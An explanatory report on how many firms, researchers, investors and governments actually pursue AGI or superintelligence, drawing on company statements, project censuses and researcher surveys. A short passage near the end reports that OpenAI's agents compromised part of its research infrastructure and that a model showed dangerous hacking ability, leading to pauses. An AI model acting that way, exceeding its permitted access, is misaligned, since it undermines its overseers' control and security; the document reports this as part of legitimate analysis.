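# Is everyone trying to build superintelligence? The evidence on how many people, firms, investors and governments pursue it

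## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. A small number of companies train the most capable models, and several of their leaders say the goal is to build one or both. When critics ask these companies to slow down, or ask governments to make them, a common reply is that everyone else is building it too. This reply matters because, if the technology is coming no matter what any one company does, nobody can fairly blame that company for building it, and a government that restrains its own industry gains little.

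The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, traces the term AGI to 1997, when it was used to contrast with "expert systems", programs that followed hand-written rules in a narrow field. Interest faded, then revived in the 2010s when OpenAI and other companies adopted the term. Bloomberg Law's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) describes AGI as a once-fringe idea that has become a rallying cry for the leading labs.

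### Who makes the claim and who denies it

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made one of the broadest versions of the claim in June 2025. In his blog post "The Gentle Singularity", quoted in The Spectator Australia, he wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that "the whole industry, not just OpenAI" was working on it.

Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, predicted in a January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. He added that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he was calling on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models, though he still warned that not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian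 powers.

Politicians tend to name one rival. When asked in September 2026 about slowing AI development on safety grounds, President Donald Trump pointed to China and said "Whoever wins AI wins", according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). Trump spoke of AI in general, a much broader category than superintelligence, and people in this debate easily conflate the two.

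Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, takes the other side. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written after the summer of 2026, he blamed the trouble on "the eccentric way this small group of companies" goes about AI. In his view, most of the field is doing something else, since the systems that win at games, study proteins or drive cars have very little to do with the large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) on which OpenAI and Anthropic have bet. His earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, treated the idea as the conviction of a circle of true believers. The AI Now Institute criticizes what people infer from the claim more than the numbers behind it. It argues that talk of AGI lends AI a "veneer of inevitability", as if another company will always get there when one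 does not, and that governments then use the supposed momentum as an excuse for inaction.

These people disagree less directly than it seems. Newport also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI *cannot* build superintelligence, but that doesn't affect how many are trying, since people have spent fortunes on projects that failed. Newport accepts that many at the two companies believe they are in a race. Someone could agree with Newport about the size of the group and with Amodei about what would happen if one member quit.

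### How the definition changes the count

OpenAI publicly defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Keep the Future Human, an essay against the pursuit of AGI, takes this as a sign that the real goal is a machine that can replace workers one for one. Business Standard gathered a range of definitions from technology leaders, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who describes software that performs "at human level". According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. That definition measures profit rather than capability, so a very profitable advertising tool might meet it.

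A researcher who searched company statements for "AGI" could leave out Anthropic, because Amodei dislikes the term and prefers "powerful AI", but one who read his definition would include the company. He means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work on its own for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A table on the interactive Keep the Future Human site treats this as equivalent to AGI and adds that Amodei had not explicitly said he wanted to build it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, equates it with superintelligence and describes Anthropic as committed to racing there. Mowshowitz's reading fits the definitions at the head of this section better, since Amodei's definition requires skill beyond that of the most capable humans. Whether Anthropic wants to build it has also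 become clearer, since Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, describes the company's founding strategy as building the technology carefully.

The American government has since made word counts nearly useless. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order borrows its definition from the existing statute on artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc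 (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

Counting by label gives some odd results. The Department of Energy now gives awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but one of the projects, AI-extended Interfacial Separations, is not close to a machine that outthinks every human. Six AI companies have signed a "Super Intelligence" accord with Trump, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which doesn't commit them to building a superintelligence. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, kept closer to the usual meaning in a post on X that Giella quotes. Lieu expects Congress to reserve the term for frontier models that have reached, or come close to, the high level of capability it normally implies.

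The word "superhuman" can also mislead. Many programs already beat the best people at one task, and their makers may have no interest in building a system that does so at nearly all tasks. In the following chapters, an organisation counts as pursuing AGI or superintelligence only if it wants to build the general kind of system, whatever it calls it.

### Three readings of "everyone"

Taken literally, the claim is that most people, or most firms, are trying to build superintelligence. But Trump's remark describes a race, which requires only one capable rival who is trying to build it, and Amodei's January argument is about what would happen if the present leaders stopped. In conversation, people switch between these three claims without noticing and use evidence for one to support another.

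In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, firms A and B train general-purpose models and say they want AGI. Firm C designs chips and D rents out data centres. Firm E has a strong research staff and a large computing cluster, which it uses for weather forecasts and drug discovery. The other five buy A's models to answer customer complaints and write routine code.

Only two of the ten firms are trying to build AGI, so the claim fails as a head count, but it holds as a description of a race because A and B are capable rivals. A's chief executive could rightly feel hurried and still be wrong to tell a newspaper that everyone is trying to build AGI. Adding ninety firms with no interest in AGI would cut the share from 20% to 2% without changing the race. If all ten firms instead announced that AGI was their goal, but only A had the chips and staff to attempt it, the head count would be 100% and A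 would have no rival.

Neither the head count nor the race settles whether others would continue if some developers stopped. If A stops alone, B carries on, and the claim is true. If A and B both stop, the answer depends on E. E may have stayed out because it saw no money in coming third, in which case it may now step in. But if its owners never wanted AGI, nobody takes over. The head count and the race are the same in both cases. Speed also matters, because Amodei's version of the claim says "nearly as fast", and a successor might need eight months or eight years. The reason for stopping matters too, since a law that halted A and B would presumably also bind E.

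Real lists of contenders are about as short as the one in the example. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *reflections on the state of the race to superintelligence*, a commentator who took the race seriously named only seven known or suspected contenders, five in the United States and one each in China and Israel. This is one person's list from the time of the model Grok 3, and the names will have changed.

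Being *able* to build something is also different from trying to build it. In his November essay, Amodei refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". This group is defined by capacity, so it would include firm E, which makes the statement relevant to the counterfactual. But the statement doesn't show how many of those actors have AGI as their goal.

A race can also continue because each participant believes the others are racing. *Making Sense of the Death Race* (If Anyone Builds It), part of the online companion to a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone, gives the cynic's explanation for why anyone would build it anyway, which is that builders assume someone else will if they don't. It grants that this may contain a little truth. If A and B both reason this way, each one's work confirms the other's assumption, even if neither wants a race. *OpenAI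 is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI itself was asking for someone to slow things down. Because builders may be acting on assumptions about each other, a chief executive's remark that rivals are building superintelligence is good evidence of what that executive believes, but rather weak evidence about the rivals.

### From stating the aim to using the products

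People are involved with AI in many ways, from the founder who wants a superintelligence to the office worker who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email. The ladder below ranks these kinds of involvement from most to least committed.

| Rung | Who stands on it | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the aim | Organisations and people who name AGI or superintelligence as their goal | Mission statements, dated remarks by leaders, government plans |
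| Working on it | Those who build general-purpose models, with or without that goal | Staff numbers, surveys of researchers, estimates of computing power |
| Paying for it | Investors, lenders and governments that fund the work | Funding rounds, company accounts, investors' stated expectations |
| Accepting it | People and governments willing to let the work go ahead | Opinion polls, votes, legislation |
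| Using its products | Customers of AI systems | User counts and sales |

Statements of aim are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are also among the most open to doubt. The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of imminent AGI is central to AI companies' sales pitch to investors, which gives a firm reason to announce the goal whether or not its research plans reflect it. Anthropic avoids the term, which shows that public statements can also understate a firm's aims.

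On the second rung, the difficulty is motive, because people can contribute to the work without sharing its aim. A chip designer, a data-centre electrician and a payroll clerk at an AGI company all help the work along, and any of them might think superintelligence is impossible or a terrible idea. Much the same is true of investors. *Keep the Future Human* argues that companies and investors are after a share of the world's labour costs, in a global economy of roughly $100 trillion, but an investor can want that share and have no interest in a machine that exceeds human ability.

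Acceptance is harder to observe, because people who say nothing about a technology may approve of it, dislike it or never have thought about it. How much polls help depends on their wording. Answers to a question about "AI" are weak evidence of support for superintelligence, and use of AI is weaker still. Newport, for example, argues that superintelligence is a fairy tale but also remarks that millions of software developers work with AI agents every day.

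Someone involved with AI at one level is not necessarily involved at the next. A person can use a chatbot every day and still vote to ban superintelligence, and a pension saver may own shares in an AI company without knowing it. "Everyone is building it" sounds most plausible when someone counts AI users as builders without saying so.

### Everyone out of how many

Any share also needs a stated denominator. If the ten firms in the earlier example employ 50,000 people, including 5,000 at A and B, and A and B run 60% of the ten firms' computing power, then the firms that pursue AGI make up 20% of the companies but have 10% of the staff and 60% of the computing power. All three figures are correct, so a speaker can choose the one that best supports their argument.

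The choice of group matters even more among real people. Those who work on general-purpose AI are a tiny fraction of humanity and a larger fraction of AI researchers, though how large depends on whether the total includes people who work on proteins and self-driving cars. A survey of staff at the leading companies would produce the highest share, partly because of who chooses to work there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to join a company that is pouring resources into them. The reverse is true of academics, so a survey of universities alone would produce too low a share.

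Compute is a better measure than head counts of who shapes the technology. *Keep the Future Human* observes that in about five years AI has turned from a research field into an engineering and product business run by some of the world's largest companies, and that researchers are no longer in charge of it. If so, a thousand sceptical professors may matter less to the outcome than one company with a very large cluster. But a company's compute doesn't show what it is trying to build, since the same chips can train new models and answer users' everyday questions. Its share of the world's chips is therefore an upper limit on the share it devotes to AGI, and often well above the real figure.

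## How many organisations say they are building AGI

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has twice tried to list every AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, in 37 countries. Almost all of this 60% increase came from a more thorough search rather than growth in the field.

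### What the surveys counted

According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum went through 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference papers and two online lists for the first survey, then ran keyword searches on Google. In 2020 the team also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and took suggestions from readers of the first survey.

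A project qualified if its members described it as AGI, or if they were doing research towards something that people consider AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. It also needed some visible activity in the previous three years, even just a blog post. A group that disbanded in 2019 therefore still counted as active in 2020. Simulations of the human brain also qualified.

The team was stricter about deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, which trains many-layered networks on data. It included a group that worked solely on deep learning only if the group explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues explained that deep learning would otherwise have dominated the results, which would have shown only that many people work on it. So for the kind of company that now leads the field, the survey in effect counted those that said they were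 aiming for AGI.

Of the 72 projects, 33 had appeared in the first survey and 39 had not. But 24 of those 39 were already running in 2017 and Baum had missed them. Adding these, plus one project that had since closed, raised the 2017 total from 45 to 70. The corrected count therefore rose from 70 to 72 over three years, as 13 projects stopped and 15 started. Crunchbase, GitHub and readers' tips supplied 26 of the 39 projects not in the first survey. With the old methods alone, the team would have found 46 projects in 2020, one more than Baum found in 2017.

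Even 72 is a minimum, because the team searched mainly in English and used only public information. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence that year, and the team guessed that about as many had none in 2020.

Most of the projects in 2020 were small. Thirty had roughly five full-time staff or fewer and another 23 had between five and fifteen, together nearly three-quarters of the list. Some were one person's hobby. Of the four with about fifty people or more, only DeepMind and OpenAI looked like what people now mean by an AGI company. The other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic projects in Lausanne that set out to simulate brains.

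Private companies ran 39 of the projects, universities 15, publicly traded companies six, non-profits six and governments three, while seven belonged to no institution (four projects count twice because they had two host institutions). Thirty-two projects were based in the United States, five in China and four in Britain. The projects had their headquarters in 23 countries. The figure of 37 countries also includes every country with a partner institution, and the Human Brain Project alone spanned 19.

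The team also recorded each project's stated goal for AGI. The most common was to benefit humanity (38 projects), followed by advancing knowledge (26). Eighteen gave no goal the team could identify. Only three said they wanted to make money, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that the count of three probably understates the profit motive, because they counted only explicit statements.

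They also kept a separate list of 39 names that advertised a focus on AGI but showed little or no AGI work. Most were small companies on Crunchbase or GitHub. Some may have been doing the work in private, but the team suspected that others used the term to attract attention or rank higher in web searches. There was about one such name for every two real projects, even though using the term brought far less benefit then than it does today.

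Nobody appears to have repeated the census since 2020. Newer lists serve other purposes. Javaheri (2024), in *AGI Research*, describes the field as an investment category for clients of PitchBook, a financial data firm. Built In's *14 Artificial General Intelligence Companies to Know* includes IBM's Watson, and credits Microsoft with entering the "applied artificial general intelligence space" through a partnership with a firm that hosts open models.

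*Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang 2007), an online guide last updated in February 2026, includes only projects that are clearly oriented to AGI, currently active and well documented in technical publications. Wang, a veteran of the older research field, leaves out Watson because its makers did not aim it at AGI. But he uses ChatGPT to represent all large language models, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share a single entry alongside academic projects such as ACT-R, a computer model of human thought. The guide is therefore useful for comparing technical approaches, but not for counting the companies trying to build AGI.

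### What the companies say now

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion, defined an "AGI lab" as an organisation with the stated goal of building AGI. Aguirre, in *Who's Involved?*, applied much the same definition in early 2025 and counted nine companies. Six are Western (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence) and three are Chinese (Zhipu AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek).

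OpenAI has the longest written record of its aims. As an American non-profit, it has to describe its mission in a yearly tax return, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the entries from 2016 to 2024. In 2016 OpenAI wanted to "advance digital intelligence" and to help the world build safe AI. By 2021 its mission was to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and it planned to develop and deploy the technology itself. It added the word "safely" in 2022. In the 2024 return it cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety. Gioino (2026) connects this change with the company's move to a for-profit structure.

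Taken literally, that sentence doesn't commit OpenAI to building anything, and a charity or a regulator could adopt it word for word. The company's plans are much more explicit. In April, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, gave the goal as putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, listed three current goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

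OpenAI's emphasis has changed somewhat. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), from the German technology site heise online, compares the April principles with OpenAI's 2018 charter and finds less about AGI in the principles and more about who will hold power. On 30 November, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*, but insisted that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants the leading developers to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI still belongs on the list, because the limits it proposes would let AI exceed human ability by some amount.

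Google DeepMind's website is more guarded about AGI than the company's reputation would suggest. The company predicts that AI, "and ultimately artificial general intelligence", could transform the world, but describes its own work as building the next generation of AI systems. On a page called *Finding humour in AI*, it gives its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Someone who read only these pages might not count it among the organisations building AGI. Aguirre quotes its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that research into general AI was part of the agreement when Google bought DeepMind, which is better evidence that the company belongs in the count.

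Anthropic avoids the term "AGI", but it counts here because its CEO, Dario Amodei, uses "powerful AI" for a similar idea. *Keep the Future Human* names Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as companies whose founders set out specifically to develop AGI.

Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence are easier to classify. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta's long-term vision was to "build general intelligence" and open-source it responsibly, and by July 2025 he was promising "personal superintelligence" instead. Elon Musk said the goal of xAI, now part of SpaceX, was to build "a good AGI" in order to understand the universe. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

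Microsoft and Amazon are harder to place. *Keep the Future Human* described Microsoft as pursuing a path substantially similar to that of the AGI companies. In November 2025 Microsoft's AI division began using the phrase "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays under human control and serves people. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) puts that phrase under the same heading as "shifting goalposts". Microsoft's stated aim is softer than Sutskever's, but it is still to build superintelligence of some kind.

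The public evidence that Amazon is building AGI is mostly the name of a lab. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched carefully for an AGI project at the company in 2020 and found none. By 2025 Amazon had an AGI research lab under David Luan, whom *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes on the talent needed to build a frontier model. The lab's name is weak evidence of the company's goal, though, because the AI industry's so-called labs often support product development more than scientific research (*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, 2026).

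### Who could actually do it

A serious contender also needs the means to train a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of the day. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* attributes the world's most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs", and its data on computing power cover five of them. Competing at this level is expensive. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion.

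The table applies both parts of the test to the eight Western organisations.

| Organisation | Stated aim | Date of wording | Means to train a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Truly general AI" for as many people as possible | 2026 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | AI and "ultimately" AGI | Current website | Yes |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI", beyond the level of a Nobel Prize winner | 2026 | Yes |
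| Meta | "General intelligence", later "personal superintelligence" | 2024, 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | "A good AGI" | 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | 2025 | Has the money and data centres |
| Amazon | Only the name of its AGI lab | 2025 | Has the money and data centres |
| Safe Superintelligence | "A safe superintelligence" | 2024 | Unclear |

Seven of the eight have stated the aim in some form, and Amazon is the eighth if a lab's name counts as a statement. Safe Superintelligence then drops out of the count for lack of evidence. It may have excellent people and ideas, but it set out to build a single final product, so outsiders have few intermediate models to judge it by.

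That leaves between five and seven companies. Few people would dispute OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta and xAI also pass, if a company that trails the leaders somewhat still counts as near the frontier. Whether Microsoft and Amazon count depends on what "means" requires. Both can pay for a frontier model and run it in their own data centres, but a definition that requires a record of training leading models under their own names might exclude them, and it is doubtful anyway that Amazon aims to build AGI. Five is therefore the more defensible figure. If the three Chinese companies on Aguirre's list all had the means, the upper figure would rise to ten.

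The newer start-ups don't change this count, because their aims hardly matter while they lack the means to compete. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the two best models from Thinking Machines Lab, a well-known start-up, scored 25 and 26 in October 2026 on an index of model capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The top five models scored between 54 and 58. Even an open-weight model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, which anyone can download and run, scored 46. FutureSearch also considers Discovery Loop, another newcomer, highly unlikely to have a frontier model for many years. Such start-ups could still catch up.

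The same test gives a much smaller number for 2020. DeepMind and OpenAI would pass, while Microsoft and Facebook had AGI groups of fewer than about fifty people. Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence did not exist. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be very hard, partly because the number of actors building it "is rapidly increasing". Their claim about growth holds up quite well, since the number of serious Western contenders has risen from two to five or more, but the total is still small.

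### The rest of the AI industry

Far more firms build or sell AI, though nobody has a reliable worldwide count. In October 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator (2026) listed 954 AI start-ups among the companies it had funded. Seven contenders would be less than 1% of that one investor's list. The directory doesn't sort start-ups by ambition, so some of the 954 may also hope to build AGI, but very few could afford to build a frontier model.

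Scale AI, which is on the same list, helps other organisations develop AI, and its customers include OpenAI. It therefore contributes to AGI development whether or not it aims to build AGI itself.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a much bigger figure of 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub. A GitHub project can be a student's weekend exercise, so the figure is a poor measure of how many organisations there are.

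Some very large companies have also had the means to build AGI without aiming to build it. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues searched closely for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter and found none. They also judged that Google Brain, then a separate research group inside Google, focused mainly on narrow AI. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that any company rich enough to build AGI will try, but that evidence has weakened since 2020. A company with the money and the chips can change its mind fairly quickly. Alibaba now says it wants AGI, Amazon has put the term in a lab's name, and Google has merged Google Brain into Google DeepMind.

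### Marketing or plan

These counts all rest on what companies say, so the AI Now Institute's point about sales pitches to investors applies to each of them. Fortune reported in 2025 that many researchers regard the industry's predictions as marketing spin. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls AGI a buzzword, meaning a term that spreads quickly, exaggerates, and sets goals vague enough for many people to agree on. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* describes a loop in which the goal of AGI adds to the hype about AI, which is then used to justify the goal.

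In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis warns against using AGI as a marketing term and insists on strictly defining it as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI runs, used the term much more loosely in March 2026, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. Kahn (2026) notes in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that recent research papers disagree. If a company can announce AGI whenever it likes, it can also announce AGI as a goal without committing to much, and the 39 projects in name only show that some firms do this.

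But marketing is a poor explanation for the oldest statements. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, AGI was a fringe idea that would have impressed few customers, yet Hassabis says the founders made AGI research part of the deal. OpenAI was a non-profit when it wrote its first mission, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". There was no AGI boom to exploit then, though the founders may have wanted to attract donors or gifted researchers.

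The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI's own research department. In a 2025 livestream reported by The Information, Pachocki set targets of building AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more advanced automated researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. It defines a "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), the 2028 system would set its own research questions.

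OpenAI also reported that its median researcher made only modest use of AI agents at the start of the year but was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices customers pay. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. According to the same figures, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. This internal use takes up computing power that OpenAI could otherwise sell to customers.

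These figures warrant some caution. OpenAI defined "research intern" and did the measuring itself, and because it sells coding agents, publishing such numbers is good publicity. Customer prices are also probably higher than what the computing costs the company. The agents still need a lot of help. A human stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

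Another problem is that an automated AI researcher is not AGI. It could be very good at machine learning but bad at running a restaurant. It would also help OpenAI make better products, so a company that cared only about profit might build one too. Building one still fits the stated aim because Altman and Pachocki expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. On that view, a company that wanted to reach AGI sooner would start with an automated researcher.

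OpenAI considers more than speed. It says it should not necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. In July 2026, after its agents compromised part of its research infrastructure, it paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks. The following month it restricted work on its new Astra model because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in a week, but researchers moved enough work to other models to offset about 85% of the drop. This suggests that OpenAI has a long queue of experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AGI is only a slogan.

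A company's statement that it is building AGI proves little on its own, since it could be marketing, but OpenAI has backed its statements with a lot of costly behaviour. Its profit motive doesn't take it off the list either, because it can want both to build AGI and to get rich from it. The marketing objection is stronger against Amazon, where the evidence of the aim is little more than the name of a lab.

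## What AI researchers say they are working towards

The companies that say they are building AGI employ only some AI researchers, but three surveys from 2024 and early 2025 cover the wider field. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16.2% of 303 researchers said they wanted to create intelligent technology. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025), and 23% of those who answered the questions on AGI put the direct pursuit of AGI first. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey in which 51% of 4,260 researchers called AGI inevitable.

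The figures differ so much partly because working on AGI, wanting it and expecting it are different things. A researcher may expect AGI, hope that it never arrives and spend her career on software that reads X-rays. Of the three figures, only the 16.2% comes from a question about what people are trying to do.

| Survey | Respondents | How the team reached them | When | Topic of the questions used here |
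|---|---|---|---|---|
| Højer and colleagues | 303 | Social media, mailing lists, research groups | November 2024 to January 2025 | Research goals |
| AAAI | 475 | Survey of the society's community | Between summer 2024 and March 2025 | Priorities, and a halt to AGI research |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | Emails to 99,516 authors of AI papers | 20 June to 22 July 2024 | Whether AGI is inevitable, and how fast to develop AI |

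### Few name intelligent machines as their goal

Højer and colleagues advertised their survey on Bluesky and LinkedIn, on seven academic mailing lists and through research groups they knew. The largest groups of respondents worked in natural language processing (research on how computers handle human language), machine learning, neuroscience and computational linguistics.

The team asked which options best described the respondents' research goals and let them choose several. The most common choice was adding to scientific knowledge (72.5%), followed by creating practically useful technology (58.1%). Another 21.8% wanted to document or criticise how technology and society affect each other, and 16.2%, or about 48 people, wanted to create intelligent technology. Many respondents chose more than one goal. The low figure for intelligent technology is more convincing because people could choose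 that goal and scientific knowledge together.

The 16.2% is only a rough measure of the share who aim at AGI, because the option read "Creating technology that qualifies for my notion of 'intelligence'", and people's notions varied. More than 80% of respondents thought intelligence involved generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, but about 30% considered existing language models intelligent already. For those people, the option described something far short of AGI. Another problem is that 35% included consciousness among their criteria, so someone who wanted to build a machine that can do any job a person can, but not a conscious one, might not have chosen the option. Højer and colleagues also suspect that the figure overstates how many researchers would choose it, because people with a special interest in intelligence were more likely to take part.

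Some of the 58.1% who want to create useful technology presumably contribute to AGI without aiming at it, for example by making language models cheaper to run, but the survey doesn't show how many.

Respondents who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely than others to think that current language models are intelligent. They may have taken up the goal because it looked reachable, or wanting it may have made them quicker to see signs of intelligence. But respondents who gave "artificial intelligence" as their main research area were among the most sceptical groups, with about 73% saying current systems were not intelligent.

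According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), 57% of 327 respondents from the Association for Computational Linguistics said in 2022 that AGI was on its way, and 58% found it concerning. Højer and colleagues recruited in a similar way two years later and drew heavily on the same field. The two surveys had different respondents and used different terms, so subtracting one percentage from the other would be misleading. Even so, the large gap between their results would be hard to explain unless many language researchers expected AGI without working towards it.

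### Most would not put AGI first, but most oppose a halt

O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of AAAI's respondents preferred "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" to the direct pursuit of AGI, which the other 23% chose. But 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

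If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% of them must have put AGI second and still opposed a halt. These answers are consistent, since a historian with no interest in military history could also object to a ban on it, and academics tend to dislike restrictions on research. Some respondents may also have doubted that a halt would work. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the majority as people who either don't support a halt or believe nobody could enforce one. A researcher in the second group might welcome a halt that everyone obeyed, yet reject a real proposal because she expects others to cheat, not because she wants to build AGI.

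The 77% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two options don't exclude each other. Anthropic describes its founding strategy as building the technology carefully, so one of its engineers could honestly choose the acceptable risk-benefit profile while working on "powerful AI". The 23% is more informative, because those respondents chose AGI even though very few people would argue for unacceptable risks.

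The Decoder reports that 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches (using the same techniques with more data and computing power) was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone can hold that view without wanting to build AGI, and the answers on priorities suggest that most of the field isn't pursuing it, at least not directly. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* assumes that the field as a whole is pursuing AGI and reports that it is doing so in the wrong way.

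The Decoder also reports that 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop. Many respondents, then, were willing to let the research continue but didn't want the companies alone to decide what happens to the result.

### Half call AGI inevitable

The UCL team asked researchers whether they agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable". 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. The team deliberately didn't define AGI. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the statement also gave no date. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 could therefore both agree.

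This question still comes close to the reasoning behind "everyone else is building it", because to call a technology inevitable is to say that it will arrive whatever any one person does. About half of the respondents accepted that idea. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same data from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a sense of technological inevitability in AI research. Like chief executives' remarks about their rivals, this sense is better evidence of what people believe than of how many are building AGI.

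Fewer wanted AI to be developed as quickly as possible. When the team asked about this, 29% said yes and four in ten said no, according to Tech Brew, which leaves roughly three in ten with no clear view. The question was about AI in general, so the 29% do not necessarily want AGI. Some of them may have had faster drug discovery in mind.

Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were significantly more likely to favour developing AI as quickly as possible. Asked to name their biggest worry about AI, 5% of them mentioned existential risk (the danger that AI wipes out or permanently disempowers humanity) or the difficulty of keeping AI in line with human values, compared with 1% of those who rejected inevitability. Hype was the biggest worry for 10% of those who rejected inevitability, compared with 2% of those who accepted it.

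There are several possible reasons why the same group is keener on speed and more worried about catastrophe. These could be the views of different people, since the 5% who fear catastrophe need not include anyone who wants to go faster. The same people could also hold both views if they think AGI is coming anyway, so that holding back would forgo its benefits and add little safety. Or people who are impressed by the technology may expect both more good and more harm from it. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that their comparisons show differences between groups rather than causes, so the survey can't show which explanation is right.

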